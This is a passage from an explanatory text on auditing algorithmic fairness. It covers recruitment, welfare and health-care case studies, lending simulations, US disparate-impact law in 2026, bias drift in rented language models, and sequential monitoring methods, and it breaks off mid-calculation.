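Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, uses TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to match job seekers with vacancies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the entire process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters, searches TalentClue with them, and reviews the matching profiles to draw up a shortlist. The employer then chooses from the shortlist. The agency kept no record of the keywords, the people the search left out or the reasons for the analysts' choices. TalentClue's filters include sex and age, and nobody recorded whether analysts used them. The company behind TalentClue didn't disclose its matching method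 to the agency or the auditors.

Overall, the process looked balanced. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once the auditors separated the vacancies by salary and working hours:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
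| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | **0.79** |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | **0.76** |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for better-paid and full-time ones. Among age groups, the gap was largest for candidates aged 46 to 55, where 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women reached a shortlist.

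Some of the difference arose before shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. In a few male-dominated sectors, shortlisting added to the difference. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlisted ones. In most sectors, though, women's share didn't change significantly between the two stages.

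Some groups hardly appeared in the records. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labor force, but the records contained none. The agency may have failed to reach them or filtered them out, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. Non-binary candidates had 285 records, of which 3.51% were shortlisted, compared with 11.89% for men. None of the 285 led to a referral to an employer, but that proves little by itself, because even at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, one would expect only one or two referrals. Spanish candidates were shortlisted 10.27% of the time, compared with 5.80% for candidates from other EU countries and 6.48% for those from outside the EU, but the audit couldn't account for language skills or the recognition of foreign qualifications.

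The results also depended on the year, so an audit of a single year could have found either a large problem or a small one. The shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to about 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. If the rates for both sexes had halved, the gap would have fallen to a little over 3 points, so the lower overall rate explains part of the improvement but probably not all of it. It isn't clear from the data whether analysts became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed.

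Galdón-Clavell's conclusion that an audit of the model alone would have passed this system goes somewhat further than the evidence. The balanced figures come from the whole hiring process, and nobody tested TalentClue's algorithm separately, so it might have failed such an audit. In addition, 24% of the records lack the candidate's sex, and there is no information on skills or experience, so the audit can't show how much of any gap came from the platform, the analysts or the candidates. It does show that a balanced total can hide large differences within a process, and that an agency without records of its own searches can't find out where those differences come from.

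### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system, and could compare its tests with live use. Smart Check was a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find a real problem in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model's code and documents and had the city run tests on the applicants' data.

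The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which directly stated a protected trait such as sex or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. A needless investigation can be distressing, so the city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

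The first version failed this test. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Here too, which group fared worse depended on the criterion. In Lighthouse's figures for the original model, 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged. But among flagged applicants, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing to warrant it, so by this measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants.

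The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among cases that hadn't, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model could learn between being non-Western and deserving investigation. On the old applications, the two groups now had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

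At this point, the city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register, on Overheid.nl, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias had largely reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed from the old process. In late November, the city announced it was shelving the project.

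The pilot showed that equal results on old applications did not carry over to new ones. Much else is uncertain, including how well the model worked. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's account. Neither the city nor Lighthouse could compare the model with the old process on the same applications, because the model had replaced that process during the pilot.

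The cutoff was probably too low, which could explain the increase in wrong flags. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population in practice. The city could have raised the cutoff, but a low cutoff doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or investigators may have judged cases differently, since the city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgment. The change could also be partly due to chance, because the pilot lasted only a few months and Lighthouse gives no margins of error. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

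A different pilot could have settled whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers. The city could have assigned a random half of the applications to the old process, then had experts check samples of flagged and unflagged applications from both halves without knowing which half each came from. It could then have compared the two processes' errors for each group directly. No pilot could answer whether a city should automate such checks at all, because that is a question about policy.

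## The policy that the system serves

A model can pass every test described so far and still carry out a policy that harms one of the groups, because those tests take as given the policy's target, cutoff, number of places, consequences and appeal procedure.

### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. One widely used algorithm, mentioned earlier, gave black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked out why in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

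The researchers had records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including their scores, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile. At the cutoff for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8.

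The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year, about equally well for black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so an examiner who compared scores with costs would have found little sign of bias. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less trust in providers. Scores that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated how ill black patients were.

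Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models did not use race and differed only in the outcome they predicted.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
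| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the hospital runs the program to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programs mostly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs overall, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs or health instead.

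The study's best-known figure, a rise in the black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure indicates the size of the disparity, but it was not produced by a model that a hospital could install.

The company behind the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its count, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was calculated from records, so it doesn't show whether anyone received better care.

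### Cutoffs and places

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes an unusual attempt to choose a cutoff for jailing defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that detention is justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, a court could equalize a tool's error rates and still have no good reason to detain the people the tool flags. Narayanan accepts that other researchers may get different answers with other methods, but any court that uses a cutoff has implicitly compared the harm of crime with the harm of detention.

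The number of places is also a choice. Suppose a city that pays for an elaborate model can afford 500 grants for poor families, and 80% of them, or 400, go to families in real need. With a simple income rule, only 70% do, but the city saves enough money for 600 grants, so 420 go to families in need. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving prediction.

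### When equal lending lowers credit scores

A fairness criterion can hurt the group it is meant to protect, depending on what happens to people after the decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model a bank that lends to people with high enough credit scores. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default. The sum of these expected changes determines whether a group's average score rises or falls.

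In their simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting costs 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive if p is above 2/3. The bank is more cautious. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit is proportional to p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, so it wants p to be above 80%.

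Suppose group A has 900 people, of whom 630 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and 270 have a 40% chance. Group B has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. If the bank is free to choose, it lends only to people with a 90% chance, who make up 70% of group A and 20% of group B.

Suppose a regulator requires equal selection rates. The bank then lends to 70% of each group, because lending less to group A would cost it more profit than it loses on bad loans to the much smaller group B. Thirty of the new borrowers in group B have only a 40% chance of repaying, and each of them can expect to lose 60 points.

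| Lending rule | Loans in group B | Average score change across group B | Bank's profit (profit on one repaid loan = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.5 | 325 |
| Equal selection rates | 70 | −3.75 | 260 |
| In group B, lend if p is above 2/3 | 40 | +14.25 | 320 |

The last rule is best for group B and costs the bank very little, but its selection rates of 70% and 40% fail the parity test by a wide margin. Equal true positive rates would be even worse for group B than equal selection rates, lowering its average by about 8 points. The order can reverse with other numbers, and Liu and colleagues prove that neither criterion is better in every case.

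They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal selection rates lowered black borrowers' average score, but requiring equal true positive rates didn't. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither requirement lowered it.

These results come from simulations rather than from observing a bank that followed such a rule. The simulations cover a single round of lending and assume that being refused a loan does not lower a person's score. A bank may underestimate how many people in a group would repay, which is one of the main reasons for wanting parity. Liu and colleagues show that criteria that increase lending are more likely to help in that case.

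The profit-seeking bank looks harmless here only because a default hurts it more than it hurts the borrower. If a lender charged enough interest for one repaid loan to cover one default, it would lend to anyone more likely than not to repay. Borrowers with a 50% to 67% chance of repaying could then expect their scores to fall.

A developer who can measure the later effects can include them in training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes how to look for the most accurate model that keeps a chosen measure of later effects within set limits. The developer needs to know what happened to people after earlier decisions, which an ordinary fairness test doesn't require.

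### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to pay the money back. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Narayanan uses it as an example of what happens without procedural protections. He writes that automated systems have often accused people of welfare fraud based on flawed data and given them no chance to appeal.

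Even when a model's error rates are equal across groups, the harm it does depends on the policy it serves. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of the families in each of two groups of 50,000 honest families, which puts 1,000 families under suspicion. If officials speak to each family before stopping any payments, and this corrects 90% of the mistakes, 100 families suffer. If the agency demands repayment at once without explaining why, all 1,000 families suffer.

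An appeal procedure can also bring inequality back. If 60% of the 500 wrongly flagged families in group A appeal but only 30% of the 500 in group B do, and every appeal succeeds, 200 families in group A and 350 in group B remain wrongly accused. An examiner should therefore find out who appeals and who wins. The examiner should also check whether the accusation lists the facts behind it, because parents can't correct a wrong figure unless the agency tells them which figure it used, and whether payments continue during an appeal.

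According to Narayanan, campaigners have found it harder to win such protections than to get statistical disparities fixed. Explanations and appeals require staff, and organizations often automate to save on staff. He also describes companies that sell their tools as fully automatic and, once errors appear, point to small print that leaves the final decision to a human.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

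Narayanan helped write a leading textbook on algorithmic fairness and came away disillusioned. He thinks asking whether an algorithm is fair can mean two things. The question may be about the algorithm's statistical properties, from which we can learn little about what happens to people. Or it may be about the whole decision-making process, which nobody can judge by looking only at the algorithm. He considers it a category error to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

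His most practical complaint is that bias audits don't check whether a tool works. Suppose the employer from the earlier example replaces its hiring tool with a lottery that passes 30% of applicants. Everybody has the same chance, so the two groups have equal selection rates and equal true and false positive rates. The lottery meets the four-fifths rule, and changing the name on an application makes no difference. Only precision differs, because it equals each group's base rate, 50% in group A and 20% in group B. An issuer could truthfully certify this useless tool on most of the usual criteria.

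Narayanan suspects that many hiring tools are not much better than a lottery. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to an applicant's video, a tool called Retorio gave it a much higher score. Companies advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. Retorio's failure doesn't prove that all such tools fail, but the companies could easily address the suspicion by publishing evidence of how well their tools predict job performance.

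He also objects that fairness measures only compare people with each other. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it would still be debatable whether courts should jail people for crimes they might commit later. Employers mostly use automated personality tests for low-paid jobs in shops and call centers, so the indignity falls mainly on poorer people, which a comparison of applicants within one company can't show.

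He thinks some disputes belong to democratic politics. In 2016, Amazon chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in those neighborhoods. An auditor can measure this gap, but no formula determines how much of the country's history of segregation a retailer must make up for.

Narayanan concedes that measurement has led to repairs. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women, British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods, and Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements. He credits the fairness movement with the public pressure behind such changes but thinks they have been few. He also admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

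The health-care study is a better reply, because its researchers used statistics to uncover a bad policy. They found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health, and would have missed it if they had compared the scores with the algorithm's own target. Measurement can therefore help examiners judge a policy if they have independent information about what it is supposed to achieve. Narayanan himself wants more quantitative research of this kind, including comparisons of costs and benefits. He also notes that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in the scattered decisions of many officials, which is a reason to keep the statistical tests.

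Fairness researchers are also broadening their own field. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness in networks and rankings depends on the whole system of interactions between people. For example, a route planner that is efficient overall can send customers away from the shops in one neighborhood. Ferrara's argument answers the criticism that the field considers only isolated individuals, but not the complaint about missing appeals.

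Narayanan's argument is a weak reason to stop testing models, because a tool that works and has a proper appeal procedure can still make more mistakes about one group than another.

### Comparing one policy with another

An organization deciding whether to adopt a system needs to know whether the system would do better than the available alternatives. The simplest comparison applies several policies to the same records. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, 19.2% of the patients who joined the program were black. If the hospital had instead enrolled the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs, 17.2% would have been black. If it had enrolled the same number with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been black, and these patients would have had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions instead of 3.3%.

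This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because actual enrollment also depended on administrative rules and other factors missing from the data. Records can also lack the outcomes needed to evaluate decisions. Narayanan cites a simulation in which an algorithm replaced judges' decisions about pretrial detention and cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The records show what released defendants did, but researchers had to estimate what the jailed ones would have done if released.

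Records also can't establish who benefits from being selected. Narayanan gives the example of two students who are equally likely to leave college, one because they are struggling and the other because they want to start a company. Counseling would probably help only the struggling student. Similarly, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from extra care, but some may be too ill for it to make a difference.

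A health system could test this in a randomized trial by assigning half its clinics to a list based on predicted cost and half to a list based on predicted health, with the same number of places at each clinic. After a year, it could compare emergency admissions among black and white patients. Assigning whole clinics is better than assigning individuals, because one patient's place may otherwise come at the expense of someone in the other half of the trial. Amsterdam's pilot had no such comparison group.

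Trials are slow, and they compare only the policies that somebody thought to try. The old policy may also be a poor standard to judge against. If caseworkers wrongly investigated one group three times as often as another, a model that reduces this to twice as often is an improvement, but the city still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

American law compares policies through the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing business necessity. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

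The business-necessity step covers the question that Narayanan finds missing from bias audits, because the employer has to defend the tool's connection to the job. But a court reaches this step only after finding a disparity, so an employer using the hiring lottery would never have to defend it.

An alternative algorithm often exists because two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. The table compares the original hiring tool with a hypothetical alternative for the same 2,000 applicants.

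| Result | Original tool | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 690 | 690 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 560 | 560 |
| Correct decisions | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Selection rates, A and B | 45% and 24% | 42% and 27% |
| Impact ratio | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| True positive rates, A and B | 80% and 80% | 76% and 90% |

With the alternative, the employer gets the same number of qualified candidates from the same number of interviews, so it would struggle to defend the original tool on business grounds. But the alternative no longer treats qualified people in both groups equally, so whether it is less discriminatory depends on the criterion. American employment cases usually start from selection rates.

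Developers can often find such alternative models because the information in applications overlaps. Years of warehouse work and a reference from a supervisor may predict performance about equally well but favor different people. With 20 possible variables, a developer can choose from more than a million combinations, even without changing the cutoff or the training method. Many of the resulting models will be almost equally accurate, and the developer can train hundreds of them and compare their impact ratios.

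For the same reason, failing to find an alternative proves little. Nobody can try every model, and a company that would rather keep its current one has little incentive to search hard. The search may also leave out a better target, such as health instead of cost, or changes outside the model, such as advertising the job more widely. A useful report on a failed search lists the models, variables and targets that the company tried and how much accuracy it was willing to give up. (The online lender Upstart and its outside monitor came to disagree about alternatives.)

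If a developer searches through a thousand models and picks the one with the best impact ratio, its lead over the others may be partly due to chance in that particular sample. The examiner should test the model on new applicants before anyone relies on it.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate it as far as possible, and they have since been rewriting their rules.

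In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on April 22, 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the law's regulator had taken that position, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The rule took effect on July 21. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the Bureau had already begun looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. A lending model that doesn't use race will rarely produce such evidence, even if its results are very unequal.

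The rule may not survive. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a civil rights group has since filed a second lawsuit.

The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule for health care. These changes matter for organizations that receive federal money because the Supreme Court decided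 in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce such regulations.

The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases. It argues that they exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Employment law is harder to change, because Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into the statute in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, whatever the agencies do. But Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

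States can also continue enforcement. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections still apply in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). A company that uses a scoring tool nationwide therefore still has a legal reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, even though federal regulators are now unlikely to ask whether it did.

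## How fairness evidence expires, and how systems are monitored

A fairness test describes a system on the day of the test, but employers, banks and courts rely on the result for months or years. During that time, the applicants, the model or both may change.

### Four ways for a result to go out of date

The population can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the hiring tool passes 90% of qualified applicants with experience and 60% of qualified newcomers, whichever group they belong to. If two-thirds of the qualified people in each group have experience, the true positive rate is 80% in both. If only a third of next year's qualified applicants from group B have experience, group B's true positive rate falls to 70%, creating a 10-point gap. A proof that covers a range of populations allows for such changes only within that range.

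The deployer can also retrain the model, usually to keep it accurate. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites a long-running clinical evaluation in which updates sometimes narrowed the performance gaps between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes made no difference. So the deployer can't assume that a more accurate version is fairer.

If the deployer rents a language model over the internet, the provider can, without asking, replace the model or change its safety filters, its default settings or the computers used to run it.

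The last cause is feedback, where a system's own decisions alter the data it meets later. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, list this alongside outside causes as a reason why fairness can drift. For example, approving loans that borrowers can't repay lowers their credit scores for the next application. Feedback can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the hiring tool estimates that 40% of applicants with a foreign forklift license are qualified, when the true figure is 70%, and the employer interviews only people with an estimate above 50%. Nobody with a foreign license gets an interview, so the employer never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. If the tool had overestimated the figure instead, the employer would have interviewed these applicants and noticed the error. Retraining on the employer's own records therefore tends to correct overestimates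 of a group but not underestimates.

The deployer knows when it retrains its own model, but it learns about a provider's change only if the provider announces the change or the results shift. It can discover a new population or a feedback loop only by looking at data.

### Thirteen months of startup pitches

The best evidence on rented models comes from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which repeated the same audit three times. Each model played the part of a venture capital fund. It read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much.

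The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Names and pronouns signaled gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). With three names for each combination of gender and origin, there were 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, making 5,400 decisions per pitch.

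The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. The second, exactly a year later, covered six, and the third, in October 2026, covered six models with six pitches each. In total, Facchini made 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Only one of the original four models, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name in the second wave. Customers choose dated versions because they are supposed to stay the same. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the dated GPT-4.1 version in January 2027.

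The GPT-4.1 version received the same prompts in both years but gave different results. In 2025, founders from elite universities got €16,950 more on average than the others, and in 2026 they got €12,966 more. This advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage of French over White American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. The penalty shrank by 60% for a Chinese university and by 79% for a British one.

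How sure one can be of this depends on whether the sample is the 5,400 answers or the 36 founder names. Several of these changes are statistically significant if it is the answers. Facchini's stricter test uses the names, because the audit is meant to apply to founders in general. On that test, no single change is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the nine effects taken together did change (p = 0.005). In a repeat five weeks after the second wave, the elite advantage had hardly moved, at 0.38, but some of the other differences, such as the advantage for women, varied about as much in those five weeks as they had in a year.

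The newer models shared the preference for elite universities. It appeared in all sixteen runs with the original pitch, across ten models from five companies. With the six pitches in the third wave, it was significant in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Female founders also got more money than male ones in all sixteen runs, though in some the difference was small.

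An auditor couldn't have used an old model's results to predict the size or form of its successor's preference for elite founders. DeepSeek V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

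### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the providers' public documents and contracts, as of late October 2026, to find out how much warning customers get.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | Actual notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |
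| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI (hosting DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | A removal date only |

None of these notice periods covers a full year, and in the two cases where the stated notice could be compared with practice, customers got half of it. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason. The promises are in documentation that the companies can edit, and no contract guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

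Providers may make smaller changes without giving a date. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic documented one such change when it brought back Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but a customer who read only the model's answers would not have known.

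Several limits affect how far to trust the study. Elite education is not a protected trait, and a fund might have good economic reasons to value it, so Facchini doesn't call the preference unfair and uses it only to see how long a measurement stays valid. The main theory, that a whole class of models shares a bias but the evidence for it applies to only one model, came after the first two waves, so those waves illustrate the theory more than they test it. The first wave didn't log which version of the model answered, so the claim that the 2025 answers came from the same GPT-4.1 version relies on the program that collected them. In three of the four comparisons between old and new models, the effect of changing the model can't be separated from the effect of a year passing.

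Some models gave unstable results even over short periods. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite preference rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the two halves of a single run. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, but one repeat per model is too few to tell whether the model had changed or the measurement was noisy.

The simplest and most secure finding is that three of the four audited models were gone within a year, since it doesn't depend on statistical inference. The evidence that a model can change while keeping the same name is decent but comes from only one model. Deployers who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid both problems because they decide when it changes.

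### Updates that leave the result intact

An audit can remain valid after some model updates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which updates preserve the audited property, mainly the gap in selection rates. In this setup, the model's owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and names the family of models that a replacement may come from, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The auditor estimates the current gap and looks for models in the family with the same gap, within a tolerance. A weak audit has to find one such model, while a strong audit has to find them all. The owner can then switch to any model the audit found and keep its audit result.

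An earlier method by Yan and Zhang instead required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the auditor's test cases. A set of test cases large enough to be useful practically forces the owner to keep the old model.

The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how flexible the family is. Learning theory usually measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the family can sort into "pass" and "fail" in every possible way. For example, there are eight ways to pass or fail two applicants from group A and one from group B, and a family of straight-line cutoffs on two features can produce all eight. But selection rates don't depend on which of the two people from group A passes, and the gap between the groups' rates is the same whether everybody passes or nobody does. This reduces the eight patterns to five.

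The statistical parity (SP) dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns, counting only those that differ in how they treat the groups. Statistical parity means equal selection rates. Five such patterns give an SP dimension of about 2.3, while eight patterns give a VC dimension of 3. Ajarra and Basu prove that the SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so checking the gap in selection rates needs no more information than learning the model and may need less.

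The required number of decisions provably grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by the square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many decisions. The number guaranteed to be enough is larger when the groups are unequal in size, and it almost triples if one group supplies 10% of the sample instead of half. For a family with infinite VC dimension, no finite number is enough.

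The formula for a sufficient number of decisions gives far too large a number for planning a real audit. With an SP dimension of 2.3, groups of equal size, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, it gives about 2.5 million decisions if its constants are taken literally. In the experiments, 1,000 decisions were enough to estimate the gap to within 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student data. The theory is more useful for showing what determines how many decisions an audit needs.

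Preserving a gap is also a modest guarantee. The definition uses only the size of the gap, so if the original hiring tool selected 45% of group A and 24% of group B, a replacement that reversed those rates would count as equivalent. A replacement could also keep both selection rates but pick less qualified people. A certificate should lapse after either update, even though the audit result would still hold.

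### Monitoring without constant false alarms

If an employer monitors a system by repeating an ordinary test every week, false alarms add up, just as they do when testing many subgroups. With 52 independent tests a year at the 5% level, 93% of employers with a fair tool would get at least one false alarm a year, and they would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Dividing the 5% chance of a false alarm among the 52 weekly tests makes each margin of error about 1.7 times as wide, and the number of tests has to be fixed in advance. Sequential methods remove the need to fix that number because they control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone looks at the results.

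*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method. An imaginary skeptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system favors one group. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a large profit is evidence that the system is unfair.

Consider a tool that passed 40% of applicants in both groups when an examiner tested it. Since then, a retraining has lowered group B's selection rate to 25%. The employer pairs each new applicant from group A with one from group B, and the skeptic bets 30% of the current wealth on group A:

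1. If only the applicant from group A passes, the wealth grows by 30%.
2. If only the applicant from group B passes, it shrinks by 30%.
3. If both pass or both fail, it stays the same.
4. If it ever reaches 20, the employer treats this as an alarm.

If only the group A applicant passes in the first pair, the wealth is 1.3. If both pass in the second pair, it stays at 1.3. If only the group A applicant passes in the third, it rises to 1.69, and if only the group B applicant passes in the fourth, it falls to 1.18.

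While the tool was fair, a win and a loss each had a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so the expected wealth stayed at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, even if the employer checks after every pair for years.

After the retraining, only the group A applicant passes in 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%, of pairs, and only the group B applicant in 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. The logarithm of the wealth now grows by an average of

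0.30 × ln 1.3 + 0.15 × ln 0.7 ≈ 0.025

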